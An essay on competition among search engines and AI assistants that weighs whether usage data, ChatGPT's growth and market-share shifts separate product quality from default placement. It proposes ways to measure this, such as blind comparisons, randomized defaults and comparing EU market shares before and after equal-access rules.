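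Advertisers may pay more if a search company faces little competition. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the average cost of a click on a Google advert rose by 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Such a small increase is weak evidence of this, since each click may have become more valuable to the advertiser. But people who search for free would have no reason to notice an unjustified increase or mention it in a survey.

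Products that were never built are even harder to account for. If investors declined to fund a search engine or assistant because the defaults were already taken, it has no users to survey, whereas Neeva had at least a few who could have described what they lost when it closed.

These losses don't necessarily harm competition, since publishers can lose readers to a better product and investors can turn down bad ideas. They matter here because all of them can occur even when users report high satisfaction.

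### Why popularity still counts

High usage and satisfaction are some evidence that people prefer a product. Nearly all the Google users in the Bing experiment kept Google when they had to choose, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that most people prefer it, some strongly. A regulator that attributed Google's popularity entirely to inertia could easily do harm.

The law also gives quality some weight. American law allows a monopoly won with a superior product. In the EU's Android case, Google could have relied on the quality of its apps if it had proved that people kept them for that reason. Usage data would have helped more if Google could have shown how people behaved when its apps had no placement advantage.

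Critics of Google sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat growth as evidence of unfairness. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that Gemini's rapid gain in market share shows that Google is extending its monopoly, partly by paying Samsung "enormous sums" for placement. Those payments may well have helped, but Google also improved Gemini during the same period, and some of the growth is clearly connected to the product. 9to5Google reports that Google credited a new image-editing model with bringing 23 million new users to the app in September 2025. Copilot also had prominent placement and did much worse. Neither a rising market share nor a retention figure is enough to separate the effect of placement from that of quality.

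### What ChatGPT's growth proves

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By late February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and in July OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users across all its products, including its programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By September, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

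Most of these people had to seek out ChatGPT by downloading an app or visiting a website. Apple added it to Siri in December 2024, but ChatGPT was already the best-known assistant by then. More than 100 million people now pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Paying is a better sign of preference than opening a free app, although subscriptions renew automatically and some subscribers will have forgotten to cancel.

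ChatGPT's success shows that a company can reach a billion people without owning a phone, an operating system or a search engine. This is evidence against the claim that defaults have already closed the market for assistants. It also weakens the case for treating every built-in assistant as a threat, because people will evidently seek out a product they value enough.

ChatGPT's growth doesn't prove that default placement has no effect. ChatGPT might have grown faster if it had opened from the main button on Android phones, and Gemini might have grown more slowly without that button. ChatGPT also had a head start that a company starting today can't repeat.

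ChatGPT has not replaced Google Search. The Next Web reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google as well. In November 2026 an OpenAI executive said the number of search-type questions in ChatGPT was about 20% of the number of Google searches, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). If that is right, ChatGPT has become a serious alternative for some searches. But its total audience is better evidence of competition among assistants than of competition in search.

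ChatGPT's lead is also shrinking. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of web traffic to generative AI services at about 53%, down from roughly 76% a year earlier, while Gemini's share has passed 25%. These figures exclude phone apps and AI features inside other products. Comscore, another analytics firm, found a similar pattern in prompts to seven assistants in the United States. According to Rijo, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%.

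Gemini's gain of 13 points may partly reflect Google's distribution starting to work, but ChatGPT lost 20 points, and the other seven went to other assistants. Claude, which has no phone or search engine behind it, is the fastest-growing service in Similarweb's data. Its growth partly answers the objection that only ChatGPT, as the first to arrive, could succeed without a default.

### Better ways to measure a fair win

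Blind comparisons are the easiest improvement on a satisfaction score. Researchers show people two answers to their own question, in random order and without brand names, and ask which is better. This removes the influence of reputation and placement. The method works well for written explanations but less well for assistants that send messages or remember their users, because these abilities take time to judge and may depend on access to the phone. If Gemini wins because it can read the screen and its rivals can't, the result reflects the rivals' restricted access.

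Choices are more realistic when people have used both products. The Bing experiment tested such choices for search. A similar trial of assistants would have to last long enough for each assistant to learn about its user, and half the participants should start with each product, because people tend to favour whichever they are used to. The result would still reflect only the products on offer today. Chen and Schwartz point out that when people choose the better product for themselves, they don't take into account that a weaker rival might have improved with more users.

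Randomly assigning defaults would measure the effect of placement most directly. A phone maker could ship half the phones of one model with Gemini on the main button and half with ChatGPT, then count how many people in each group used Gemini six months later. Suppose 60% of the first group and 25% of the second used it. The 35-point difference would be the effect of the default, while the 25% would be people who wanted Gemini enough to find it themselves. The American search judgment makes such a trial easier because its rule on payments for Gemini treats each phone separately. A phone maker would still need a reason to run the trial and publish the results, so a regulator might have to ask for it.

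Researchers can also check whether users stay when a product gets worse. If a company can noticeably lower quality and lose few users, the size of its audience is weak evidence of merit. Allcott and colleagues note that Google's internal experiments suggested it could make its search engine significantly worse without losing much revenue. Gemini may offer a natural test, because on 9 October 2026 Google removed the stronger models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Comparing Gemini's daily use before and after that date with the trend for other assistants would show how much free users cared. Alphabet doesn't publish daily use, so only Google can make that comparison at present.

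The EU's Android order will create another test. From August 2027, rival assistants in the EU should have the same access to the phone as Gemini, while Google can keep its restrictions in other countries. Researchers could then calculate:

**effect of equal access = change in Gemini's share in the EU − change in its share elsewhere**

If Gemini's share held up as well in the EU as elsewhere, Google could fairly say that Gemini's advantage in functions was not what kept people using it. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because Gemini would still be preinstalled on many new phones, and people may take a year or more to notice that the alternatives have improved.
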